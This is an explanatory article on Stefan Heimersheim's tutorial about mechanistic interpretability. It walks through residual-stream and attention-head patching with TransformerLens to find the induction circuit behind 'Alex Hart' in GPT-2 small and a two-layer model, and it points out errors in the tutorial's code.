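# Stefan Heimersheim's Tutorial "How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 Lines of Code or Less"

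## The tutorial, its author and the background it assumes

Stefan Heimersheim published *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a short programming tutorial subtitled "in 50 lines of code or less", on the forum LessWrong in January 2023. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining and changing its internal parts. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares it to recovering source code from a compiled program. The tutorial works through one example, the text "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex". A small language model gives "Hart" a much higher score than any other name as the next word, and Heimersheim shows how to find the parts of the model that produce this prediction.

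Heimersheim, who posts on the forum as StefanHex, wrote the tutorial while in the winter 2022 cohort of the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which pairs newcomers to AI alignment research with mentors. All the code is also in a notebook for Google Colab, a service that runs Python in a web browser. The post was up by 27 January 2023, when Heimersheim logged its first correction.

Heimersheim came to mechanistic interpretability from astronomy. His profile at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, *Stefan Heimersheim*, lists a Cambridge PhD on Bayesian inference and 21 cm cosmology, which uses a radio signal from hydrogen to study the early universe. He later joined Apollo Research, where he worked on splitting a network's parameters into interpretable pieces and on detecting deception in language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and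 colleagues, still lists him there in January 2025. He then worked at FAR.AI until February 2026 before moving to Google DeepMind. The tutorial predates all of these jobs.

Heimersheim promises that a reader can get up to speed on practical research in one weekend, but he expects the reader to already understand the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most language models since. This includes its residual stream, its attention and MLP layers, and how it makes a prediction. Some overview of the field also helps, and he suggests one of Nanda's talks. The programming requirements are modest. Readers need basic Python and some familiarity with array indexing, but they don't need to know PyTorch (the software library in which the models run) or have any hardware beyond what a free Colab account provides. The announcement of a one-hour talk by Heimersheim, *Mechanistic Interpretability Demo*,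 lists the same requirements.

The tutorial does not teach transformers from scratch, and the weekend does not include the time a reader may need to learn about them. Heimersheim links to Nanda's glossary and Jay Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer* for that background. Nanda also recommends Alammar's piece, but warns that it explains an older encoder-decoder design, which confused him when he used it as a guide to GPT-2.

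### One sentence inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. Most simple words are a single token that includes the space before the word, so the answer in Heimersheim's example is " Hart" with its leading space. Other words split into more than one token, as when " ethernet" becomes " ether" and "net". TransformerLens, the library the tutorial uses, also adds a beginning-of-text token at the start of the prompt, bringing it to twelve tokens.

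| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | (start) | Her | name | was | Alex | Hart | . | Tomorrow | at | lunch | time | Alex |

The three positions that matter in the example are pos4 (the first "Alex"), pos5 ("Hart") and pos11 (the final "Alex", where the model has to predict what comes next).

GPT-2 small, the model with which the tutorial opens, turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes its position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to. The prompt has twelve of these vectors, and Heimersheim pictures them as parallel lanes. The model has twelve layers, and each layer consists of an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). In the naming of TransformerLens,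 one layer computes:

```
resid_mid  = resid_pre + attention(resid_pre)
resid_post = resid_mid + MLP(resid_mid)
```

Both parts only add to the stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless a component cancels it. For this reason, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing of its own, and two layers can communicate through it even with many others between them.

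An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions to later ones. GPT-2 small has twelve in each layer, and they work in parallel. At every position a head computes three short vectors of 64 numbers from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To settle how much pos11 takes from pos5, the head forms the dot product of the query at pos11 and the key at pos5 and divides it by √64. A softmax then converts the scores for all permitted source positions into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern, and researchers say that a head "attends" to the positions where the weight is large. Finally the head averages the value vectors using the weights, maps the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the residual stream at pos11. If x[j] is the head's input at position j, and one leaves out bias terms, this comes to:

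```
A[i, j]   = softmax over j of ( q[i] · k[j] / √64 )
output[i] = W_O · Σ_j A[i, j] · W_V · x[j]
```

Queries and keys determine where a head moves information from, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two computations are separate. A head can select pos5 because of one fact about that position and then copy a different fact from it, and the circuit in the tutorial depends on this ability.

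The MLP processes each position separately and moves no information between positions. It expands the vector at a position from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and maps the result back to 768. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The model predicts the next token at every position, so the logits at pos4 are for the token after the first "Alex", and those at pos11 are for the token after the second.

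This is also why information can move only to later positions. During training the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and if pos4 could attend to pos5, the model could use the very token it is meant to predict. GPT-2 therefore sets the score between a query and any later key to minus infinity, which makes the weight after the softmax zero. Attention is the only way to move information between positions, so the residual stream at pos4 can't contain any information from "Hart". Anything that depends on both the first name and the surname must be computed at pos5 or later and reach pos11 before the end of the last layer.

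### Induction heads

A person would complete the sentence by looking back for the earlier "Alex" and repeating the word after it. Induction is the general form of this rule, which predicts [B] after [A][B] … [A]. It works for any pair of tokens, including pairs absent from the model's training data. In Nanda's example, many surnames can follow " James", and general statistics about English can at best suggest the common ones, but if " James Bond" has already appeared in the text, " Bond" is likely to come next.

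Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic first described attention heads that do this in December 2021. They studied transformers with attention layers but no MLPs, and compared a one-layer model with a two-layer one. The one-layer model could copy crudely, and by their measure 10 of its 12 heads did a significant amount of copying. Such a head might raise the score of "Hart" at pos11, but only because "Hart" is the kind of token that can follow "Alex". It cannot use the fact that "Hart" did follow "Alex" earlier, because when the first layer runs, pos5 holds only its own token and position, and nothing about the token before it.

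A second layer solves this problem. In the first layer, a previous token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the stream at pos5 holds both "Hart" and "the token before this is Alex". In the second layer, the induction head's query at pos11 encodes "Alex" and matches the key at pos5, which reflects what the previous token head wrote there. The induction head therefore attends to pos5, copies "Hart" and raises its logit. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the output of the first feeds into the key of the second. The two heads form an induction circuit, though Heimersheim notes that many people call the whole circuit an induction "head".

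The name comes from inductive reasoning: B followed A before, so B will probably follow A again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the term in a way that researchers can apply to a model of any size. They feed the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and increase that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, ordinary word statistics don't help. By that standard, a single English sentence with a plausible name in it is a fairly weak test. The prompt also gives the model little evidence, since only one token repeats before the model has to predict the answer. Nanda points out that single tokens often recur in text by chance, and that models learn to use longer repeated strings as additional evidence.

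Language models predict better the more text they have already seen, an effect called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads account for most of it. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, experiments that disable a single head. Induction heads formed in the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. They rated their evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

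Later work has supplied some causal evidence in bigger models, at least for narrow tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A model of 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference to any of the models. Nanda reports that induction heads occur in every model of more than one layer that anyone had examined, up to at least 13 billion parameters. They are a sensible target for a first exercise because newcomers know roughly what to expect and real models use the mechanism.

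After GPT-2 small, Heimersheim turns to gelu-2l, a two-layer model from a set of toy models that Nanda trained for interpretability work. It has a residual stream of 512 numbers and was trained on 80% web text and 20% Python code. It also has MLPs, although Heimersheim first described it as attention-only, an error he corrected on 27 January. The mathematical analysis by Elhage and colleagues covers attention-only models, so it does not apply to gelu-2l without further argument, and Heimersheim has to support his claims with experiments.

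### What TransformerLens adds

An ordinary implementation of a language model takes in text and returns logits, with no convenient way to access the values computed in between. Nanda explains in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* that he wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team because he was frustrated with the open-source tools for looking inside models. The whole tutorial relies on two of the library's features.

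The command `logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)` runs the model as usual and also returns a cache, which is a dictionary of almost all the model's internal values. Each entry has a fixed name, such as `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after layer 6 (TransformerLens counts layers from 0) or `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` for the attention patterns in layer 0. With the Alex Hart prompt and GPT-2 small, a residual stream entry is a 1 × 12 × 768 array, whose dimensions are the number of prompts, the number of positions and the width of the stream.

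The other is the hook, a user's function that TransformerLens calls at a named point in the model, where it can read or change the values. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, each named point has a small module that normally passes its input through unchanged. Once the user attaches a function, the library passes it the current values as an array. If the function returns another array of the same shape, the rest of the model runs on that one. A hook attached by hand stays in place until the user removes it, so a forgotten hook can silently distort the next experiment.

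A cache only lets a researcher observe the model's internal values. A value at pos5 may correlate with the surname without affecting the prediction. A hook lets the researcher change that value and see whether the prediction changes. Heimersheim combines the two in activation patching, which overwrites chosen internal values in one run with values saved from another and measures the effect on the output.

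Heimersheim starts with a behaviour that the model can already perform and spends a few minutes thinking about what information the task requires. Here the model has to detect that the last "Alex" is a repetition and fetch the token that came after the earlier one. He then patches the residual stream, which is the first thing he tries with any new behaviour, to see at which layers and positions each name matters. He does this in GPT-2 small and again in gelu-2l, where the results are cleaner. Next he patches the outputs of individual attention heads, first at all positions together and then at one position at a time. He uses the results to guess what each head does, and only then plots the attention patterns to check whether the heads attend to the positions his guesses require.

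## Tracing information with residual stream patching

Heimersheim first checks that GPT-2 small shows the behaviour. The library's `utils.test_prompt` function takes a prompt and an expected answer and prints the model's top predictions with their scores. After "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", " Hart" ranks fourth, behind verbs and well ahead of any other name.

The model's prediction of "Hart" over other names depends on three tokens in the prompt, which are the surname, the first "Alex" and the second "Alex". For each token, Heimersheim writes a copy of the prompt that changes only that token. The original is called the clean prompt, and the copies are called corrupted prompts.

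| Changed token | Corrupted prompt | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Surname (pos5) | Her name was Alex Carroll. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex | The answer becomes " Carroll" |
| First "Alex" (pos4) | Her name was Sarah Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex | No earlier "Alex" to match |
| Second "Alex" (pos11) | Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Sarah | No earlier "Sarah" to match |

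Heimersheim explains the corruptions with a shorter sentence ending in "When Alex", whose last token is at pos8, but his code uses the longer one. He also once places the first "Alex" at pos5 and the surname at pos6. The correct positions are pos4 and pos5, which he uses in the code and the rest of the post.

A replacement needs the same number of tokens as the word it replaces. If the new surname split into two tokens, every later token would move one place to the right, and pos11 in the corrupted run would be " time" instead of the final "Alex". The code would still run and draw a plot, because the longer prompt also has a pos11. Printing `model.to_str_tokens(prompt)` for both prompts would reveal the shift (the method is misnamed `str_to_tokens` in the post's footnote, but correct in its code). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) avoids the problem by using only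 one-token names, places and objects. It studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification.

Patching only reveals parts of the model that respond to the change in the prompt, so the choice of corrupted prompt also limits what an experiment can find. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows this on the same task. Wang and colleagues had identified three main heads that copy the correct name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject ("John" in the example), patching with the logit difference as the score found only one of the three. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Heimersheim's use of three corruptions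 is therefore sensible, but all three replace one name with another, so they would not reveal a head that only registers that some name belongs at a position.

### Patching one position

In the first experiment, Heimersheim runs the model on the "Carroll" prompt and saves its internal values. He then runs the clean prompt and, partway through, replaces the residual stream at pos5 with the saved one.

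```
_, corrupt_cache = model.run_with_cache(corrupt_prompt)

def patch_residual_stream(activations, hook,
                          layer="blocks.6.hook_resid_post", pos=5):
    # replace one position, leave the others alone
    activations[:, pos, :] = corrupt_cache[layer][:, pos, :]
    return activations

model.add_hook("blocks.6.hook_resid_post", patch_residual_stream)
```

The underscore in the first line discards the logits, which this step doesn't need. Inside the function, `activations` is the residual stream of the current run, and the `hook` object identifies the point in the model. The arguments `layer` and `pos` determine which saved values to use. The index `[:, pos, :]` selects all 768 numbers at one position, and the assignment replaces them with those from the "Carroll" run. The `return` is optional here because the assignment edits the array in place, but Heimersheim keeps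 it because other kinds of edit require it.

The last line attaches the function just after layer 6. The name of that point must match the default for `layer`, otherwise the function inserts values from the wrong layer without raising an error. Writing `corrupt_cache[hook.name]` avoids this, since TransformerLens gives every hook function the name of the current point.

With the patch in place, " Carroll" rises to third and " Hart" falls to rank 1,920. So after layer 6, pos5 still holds surname information that the model needs for its prediction at pos11. Calling `model.reset_hooks()` next removes the patch before it can affect the run that fills the next cache.

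### Scoring a full sweep

To cover the whole model, Heimersheim patches at 13 points (before layer 0 and after each of the twelve layers) and at all 12 positions, which takes 156 runs. He uses `model.run_with_hooks`, which attaches a patch for a single run and then removes it. The score for each run is the logit difference at pos11:

```
score = logit(" Hart") - logit(" Carroll")
```

A year later, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explained why they trust the logit difference more than ranks or probabilities. Ranks change only when one token overtakes another, so they can miss a real contribution that is too small to change the order, or attribute the whole change to the one component that happens to tip it. Probabilities depend exponentially on the logits, so adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending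 on the starting probability. The logit difference is closer to how the model works, because each component adds to the residual stream and the difference is a roughly linear function of that stream.

Subtracting one surname's logit from the other's also cancels anything that affects both equally. This matters in the Alex Hart prompt because verbs rank above the surname. A patch that made verbs less likely would raise the probability of "Hart" without affecting which surname the model associates with Alex, but it would leave the logit difference unchanged.

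Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In GPT-2 small, head 11.10 works against the correct name in indirect object identification, so patching it back into a corrupted run should lower that name's probability. But the probability was already only 0.03 and had little room to fall. They missed the head when they measured probability and found it when they measured the logit difference. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, also uses a logit-based patching score because it varies more smoothly than probability.

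Heimersheim admits in a footnote that his own version is "somewhat unprincipled", since "Carroll" might not be involved at all. This is a fair criticism of two of the three experiments. "Carroll" is the right answer to the first corrupted prompt, but it appears in neither of the prompts that contain "Sarah", where it is just an arbitrary surname for comparison. He notes that researchers usually test all the symmetrical combinations of names. Many also rescale the score so that results from different prompts are comparable:

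```
restored = (patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted)
```

On this scale, 1 means the patched run scores like the clean run, and 0 means it scores like the corrupted run. The tutorial plots the raw difference instead.

### Reading the plots for GPT-2 small

Heimersheim draws each sweep as a grid with positions from left to right and layers from top to bottom. A cell is blue if the patched model still favours "Hart", red if it favours "Carroll", and white if it favours neither. Information can move only to the right and downward. Row 0 of the array holds the values from before layer 0, so the values after layer 6 are in row 7.

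The values of some cells follow from the architecture, so a reader can use them to check the code. In the surname experiment, the two prompts are identical through pos4, so patching any of the first five columns has no effect. Patching pos5 before layer 0 is equivalent to typing "Carroll" into the prompt, and patching pos11 after the last layer replaces the final prediction, so both cells should equal the score of the unpatched "Carroll" run.

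The surname information moves from pos5 to pos11 mostly around layer 10, with some movement in the layers before and after. This agrees with the result of the single patch, where pos5 still mattered after layer 6.

When Heimersheim replaces the first "Alex" with "Sarah", the effect begins at pos4 and appears at pos5 around layer 4. The model thus stores information about the first name at the position of the surname, which is what a previous token head would do. This information seems to reach pos11 around layers 5 and 6. After layer 7, patching any position before pos11 no longer has an effect.

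The two plots suggest a more complicated mechanism than the textbook induction circuit, in which one head finds the surname and copies it in a single step. Information that depends on the first name reaches pos11 several layers before most of the surname information does, and it may affect where the later layers attend. Wang and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the same model, where some heads pass on the location of a name and others (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) copy the name itself. One of their previous token heads, 4.11, also fits the plot. The match is only suggestive, since their task is different and Heimersheim does not patch individual heads in GPT-2 small.

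The third plot, in which "Sarah" replaces the final "Alex", is trivial. The prompts are identical through pos10, so 143 of the 156 patches change nothing. The other 13 are all at pos11, the only position where the two runs differ, so each reproduces the corrupted run's result exactly. More generally, patching every position at the same layer reproduces the other run, because the residual stream is the later layers' only input. The short patching example in the TransformerLens documentation patches every position in this way, so it demonstrates the syntax but can't show where information is located.

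For the two "Sarah" experiments, the post shows only the new line `corrupt_prompt = ...`. A reader who runs that line and then the loop will get the surname plot again, because `corrupt_cache` still contains the "Carroll" values. Updating the cache requires calling `run_with_cache` again for each corrupted prompt.

### Necessary and sufficient values

Heimersheim patches corrupted values into a clean run. He and Nanda later called this noising, and called patching clean values into a corrupted run denoising. If noising breaks the prediction, the clean values were necessary for the behaviour. Denoising tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. According to a proof in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), noising cannot fully recover components that can replace each other, and denoising cannot fully recover components that only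 work together.

The surname experiment is a partial exception, because its corrupted prompt has its own answer. A patch that makes the model favour "Carroll" instead of "Hart" is noising for "Hart" and denoising for "Carroll", so it shows that the values at pos5 are enough to change the surname. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats its prompt pairs similarly, counting the disruption of one answer as the recovery of the other. It also warns against assuming that the model represents both answers symmetrically, though that assumption seems safe enough for two ordinary surnames.

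The first-name experiment does not have this ambiguity. With "Sarah" in place of the first "Alex", the model has no surname to copy, so the patch can only weaken the preference for "Hart". The cells turn white or light blue instead of red, which shows that the first-name information at pos5 is necessary around the middle layers. The tutorial does not test whether this information is also sufficient. One could do so by saving the values from the clean run, running the prompt with "Sarah Hart", and restoring only pos5 after about layer 4. If the preference for "Hart" returned, the information would be sufficient.

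The logit difference is also most likely to mislead in white cells. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model pushes its predictions towards uniform, which reduces the gap between any two answers. In denoising, this damage can look like recovery because it lowers the score of the wrong answer. In noising, it looks like the loss of necessary information. A red cell is much harder to explain this way, because general damage would not be expected to favour "Carroll". For the first-name plot, readers can check for such damage by printing the two logits separately and seeing whether the model still makes sensible predictions overall.

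### Patching compared with ablation

A simpler way to test whether a value matters is to remove it. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim rarely uses either, because they "can mess up your model and produce weird results". A likely reason, given by Wang and colleagues, is that zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a constant. They found zero ablation noisy and switched to averages over sentences of the same form, which remove only what varies between those sentences.

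Ablation is also less specific than patching. Setting pos5 to zero would remove the surname and much other information, including that the token is a name. Patching from the "Carroll" run changes only the surname. The interpretability library *reward-lens* (2026) therefore reserves zero ablation for cases where no suitable pair of prompts exists.

Another option is to corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the names. Zhang and Nanda tried this on indirect object identification and found that it disrupted the model's mechanism as well as its information. On clean prompts, the name-copying heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda instead swapped one name for another, the heads behaved normally and followed the swap.

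Even a patch from a real run creates an unusual state. After Heimersheim overwrites pos5, the positions between it and pos11 may still contain traces of "Hart", a mixture that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that patching and related methods often push a model's internal values away from those it normally has. In principle, a patch could therefore give the expected answer through a mechanism the model never uses on real text.

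In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for this in several models, including GPT-2 small, using residual stream patches and other interventions. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is fairly reassuring for the tutorial's method, but the test cannot rule the problem out because it is unreliable when each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal.

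### A cleaner result in a two-layer model

In GPT-2 small, each movement of information spreads over several layers. Heimersheim guesses that the model runs several variants of the same algorithm because it is much larger than the task requires, or that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, encouraged redundancy. He therefore repeats the first two experiments in gelu-2l, a two-layer model with only three points to patch at each position, so a sweep takes 36 runs.

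Information about the first name moves from pos4 to pos5 in layer 0, then to pos11 in layer 1. Information about the surname moves from pos5 to pos11 in layer 1. Both now reach the final position in the same layer, as in the textbook induction circuit. The post's caption for the second plot wrongly describes it as another change to the first name, but the prompt it gives contains "Carroll".

Heimersheim writes that gelu-2l can "just about" do the task and, soon after, that it is really good at it. He gives no rank or score, so `utils.test_prompt` is worth running on the new model before patching. The cache, the list of layers and the token numbers of the two answers also need rebuilding. Reusing the old cache at least causes an error here, because the two models' vectors differ in length.

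Only attention moves information between positions, so at least one head in layer 0 must write first-name information into pos5, and at least one head in layer 1 must bring the surname to pos11. Residual stream patching cannot identify these heads because it replaces the combined output of all earlier components at a position. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches like these and then moving to smaller components, and the tutorial follows this order.

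## Finding the heads and testing the induction explanation

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads before writing to the residual stream, so Heimersheim has to separate them before he can patch one head alone. TransformerLens has a hook for each step of the attention calculation. In layer 0 they are:

| Step | Hook | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | `blocks.0.attn.hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | batch, position, head, head size |
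| Query-key scores | `blocks.0.attn.hook_attn_scores` | batch, head, query position, key position |
| Attention weights | `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` | batch, head, query position, key position |
| Weighted sum of values | `blocks.0.attn.hook_z` | batch, position, head, head size |
| Output of each head | `blocks.0.attn.hook_result` | batch, position, head, stream width |
| Sum over all heads | `blocks.0.hook_attn_out` | batch, position, stream width |

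As an example, Heimersheim recomputes the score with which head 0.1 (head 1 in layer 0) attends from "Hart" at pos5 to "Alex" at pos4:

```
q = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_q"][0, 5, 1, :]
k = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_k"][0, 4, 1, :]
score = q @ k / math.sqrt(model.cfg.d_head)
# same number: cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_attn_scores"][0, 1, 5, 4]
```

The head number is the third index for queries and keys but the second for scores, which is easy to mix up. The other hooks cover the remaining steps, from the softmax to the output matrix W_O. The post compares hand-computed values with cached ones using `==`, which can return `False` because of rounding, so `torch.allclose` is a better check.

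The vocabulary for direction is also confusing. A head that attends from pos11 to pos5 moves information from pos5 to pos11. Researchers often call the earlier token the source and the later one the destination, and Heimersheim suggests "key side" and "query side" as safer names. Swapping the two indices gives the score for attention to a later token, which the model masks, so a score near −100,000 usually means the indices are swapped. Heimersheim and Nanda also use "source" and "destination" in an unrelated sense, for the two runs in a patching experiment.

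### Patching one head at a time

By default TransformerLens skips the separate head outputs to save time. The user has to enable them before building the corrupted cache, otherwise the cache has no `hook_result` entries to patch from:

```
model.cfg.use_attn_result = True
_, corrupt_cache = model.run_with_cache(corrupt_prompt)

def swap_head(result, hook, head):
    # replace one head's output at every position
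    saved = corrupt_cache[hook.name]
    result[:, :, head] = saved[:, :, head]
    return result
```

The post shows the setting but not the new call to `run_with_cache`. In the residual stream sweep, `n_layers` counted the points to patch, which is one more than the number of layers. If the loop here reuses that value, it tries to patch a layer that doesn't exist. Resetting `n_layers` to `model.cfg.n_layers` fixes this. The line in the loop that computes the logit difference also lacks the backslash needed to continue it onto the next line. Depending on the indentation, Python either reports an error or silently stores only the score for "Hart".

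Patching each head at all positions at once takes one run per head. The residual stream of gelu-2l has 512 dimensions, so if its heads have 64 each, like those of GPT-2 small, each of its two layers has eight heads and the sweep takes 16 runs. (`model.cfg.n_heads` gives the actual number per layer.) Head 1.6 matters most, followed by 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1.

Heimersheim adds a loop over positions before looking at the attention patterns of these four heads, though he could skip this step. The loop multiplies the number of runs by twelve. Head 0.2 writes information about the first name into pos5. Head 1.6 writes the surname into pos11, with a smaller contribution from 1.1. Heads 0.1 and 1.6 also write something into pos11 that changes when either "Alex" changes.

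Most cells in this plot are the same blue as the unpatched model, because most heads at most positions have no effect. Heimersheim also subtracts the clean logit difference, so that only cells with an effect are coloured. The architecture provides another check on the code. No attention follows layer 1, so a head in that layer can affect the prediction only through its output at pos11, and an effect at any other position indicates a bug.

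### Two ways to complete the name

Before looking at attention patterns, Heimersheim works out how a two-layer transformer could do the task at all. He finds two algorithms. The first is the standard induction circuit, in which the layer 1 head finds pos5 by the name "Alex" that a previous token head has copied there. In the second, the model matches a position instead:

1. In layer 0, a previous token head copies the position of the first "Alex", pos4, into pos5.
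2. Also in layer 0, a duplicate token head at pos11 finds the earlier "Alex" and copies its position, pos4, into pos11.
3. In layer 1, a head at pos11 searches for a position marked "pos4", finds pos5 and copies "Hart".

Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that models whose residual stream contains position embeddings can use a second induction algorithm. Models with rotary attention can't, because rotary attention applies position only inside the attention calculation. Elhage and colleagues also explain that a head can learn to select a fixed offset between positions. So in principle, a layer 1 head that received "pos4" from a duplicate token head could attend to the next position, pos5, without a previous token head. Heimersheim doesn't consider this variant.

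He assigns the roles by comparing each head's response to the three corrupted prompts:

| Head | Where its output matters | Changes that matter | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | pos5 | First "Alex" only | Previous token head |
| 0.1 | pos11 | Either "Alex" | Duplicate token head |
| 1.6 | pos11 | Surname, either "Alex" | Matching and copying head |
| 1.1 | pos11 | Surname | None |

Head 1.6's output from the "Carroll" run makes the model favour "Carroll", while its output from a run with mismatched first names leaves the model with almost no preference. This is what we would expect from a head that finds a name and copies what follows it.

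The plots support the first algorithm better than the second, for a reason the post doesn't mention. Replacing the first "Alex" with "Sarah" leaves every position unchanged. If head 0.2 wrote only "the token before this is at pos4", its output would be nearly the same in both runs, and patching it would have little effect. Since patching it does matter, 0.2 must carry information about the name itself. It may also carry the position, but none of the three corrupted prompts could show that.

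### What the attention patterns add

Heimersheim then displays the attention weights with CircuitsVis, a library for interactive plots. Head 0.1 looks like a duplicate token head, head 0.2 looks like a previous token head, and head 1.6 attends from pos11 to the surname, all as predicted. In a caption, the previous token head is 0.1, but according to the main text and the patching results it is 0.2.

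Heimersheim writes that he can't recognise what head 1.1 is doing, and the post doesn't investigate further. The head may copy any plausible surname from earlier in the text, which would explain why it responds to the surname but not noticeably to the first name. A prompt with two full names, such as "Alex Hart" and "Sarah Carroll", would test this, because a general surname copier would not favour the correct surname.

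Attention patterns are useful for checking a prediction made beforehand, but they are weaker evidence than patching. A large attention weight moves little information if the value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads with nothing to match attend to the first token and do nothing, so they recommend multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector before plotting. The pattern of head 1.6 also can't show why the head attends to pos5, because the head's dependence on a previous token head isn't visible in the pattern.

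### Exploratory and confirmatory patching

Heimersheim concludes that "we can be pretty certain" of a simple induction circuit consisting of heads 0.2 and 1.6. He thinks a second variant based on head 0.1 probably exists, but wants to confirm it by patching the position embeddings. He leaves the composition scores, which measure how strongly one head's weights feed into another's, for a later post.

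This is an exploratory result by the standards Heimersheim later set out with Nanda. They use exploratory patching to form a hypothesis, changing one component at a time with prompts that differ in one narrow respect. Confirmatory patching tests the hypothesis by changing many components together over a broad set of prompts that varies everything the circuit should depend on. A confirmatory test here would corrupt the output of every head except 0.2 and 1.6 and check that the model still favours the right surname for many names and sentence forms. The tutorial uses one sentence with a few substitutions, and patching results apply only to the kind of prompt they come from.

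Noising and denoising can also reveal different heads, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with three components, of which only C connects to the output:

| Circuit | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | A, B and C | Only C |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | Only C | A, B and C |

The proposed circuit is an AND, because head 1.6 needs head 0.2 to mark the surname, so the tutorial's noising experiments suit it well. Denoising 1.6 would probably restore "Hart" without any repair to 0.2, because the saved output of 1.6 was computed with 0.2 working. The name-matching and position-matching routes may be closer to an OR. Corrupting 0.1 disables only the position-matching route, so a small effect could mean that this route is weak or that the other one compensates. Corrupting 0.1 and 0.2 together, and denoising each, would help distinguish these explanations.

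Backup heads are a real example of an OR. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small, other heads that are normally almost inactive took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling a component usually still has a visible effect, but a smaller one than its importance warrants. This is less of a concern for 1.6 than for heads in a deep model, because the other heads in layer 1 run in parallel with it and only the final MLP can compensate for its loss. Layer 1 heads could, however, compensate for the loss of 0.2.

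A head that works against the correct answer, as 11.10 does in GPT-2 small, would appear in the tutorial's plots only as a slightly darker blue, so it would be easier to spot in the version with the baseline subtracted. Heimersheim found negative heads like this when he and Jett Janiak applied the same workflow to a harder task in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (2023), where the model has to supply the next argument name in a function's documentation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe negative heads as an unsolved problem because a circuit that leaves them out can appear to explain all of the model's performance while missing half of the heads that help.

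### The missing checks

The easiest further test is the repeated sequence of random tokens that Olsson and colleagues use to define induction heads. If the sequence has n tokens and i is a position in the second copy, a single run can test all three proposed roles:

```
previous token head:   attention from i to i - 1
duplicate token head:  attention from i to i - n
induction head:        attention from i to i - n + 1
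```

Averaging each weight over the second copy gives every head a score for each role. Later work on the same model supports the role of head 1.6 in induction. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, decomposed the output of gelu-2l's second attention layer into about 16,000 features, each a direction that ideally represents one concept. One feature became active when induction would predict "board" as the next token, and head 1.6 accounted for 94% of the variance in its activity. Of 586 features that came mainly from 1.6, 450 passed a behavioural test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 features to which 1.6 contributed little.

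This is much broader evidence than one sentence about Alex Hart, and it makes the claim about the copying half of the circuit fairly secure. It doesn't establish that head 0.2's output determines where head 1.6 attends. Kissane and colleagues also note that head 1.4, which is not among the tutorial's four important heads, gets a partial score on random tokens, so a single prompt can miss heads that contribute to induction on other inputs.

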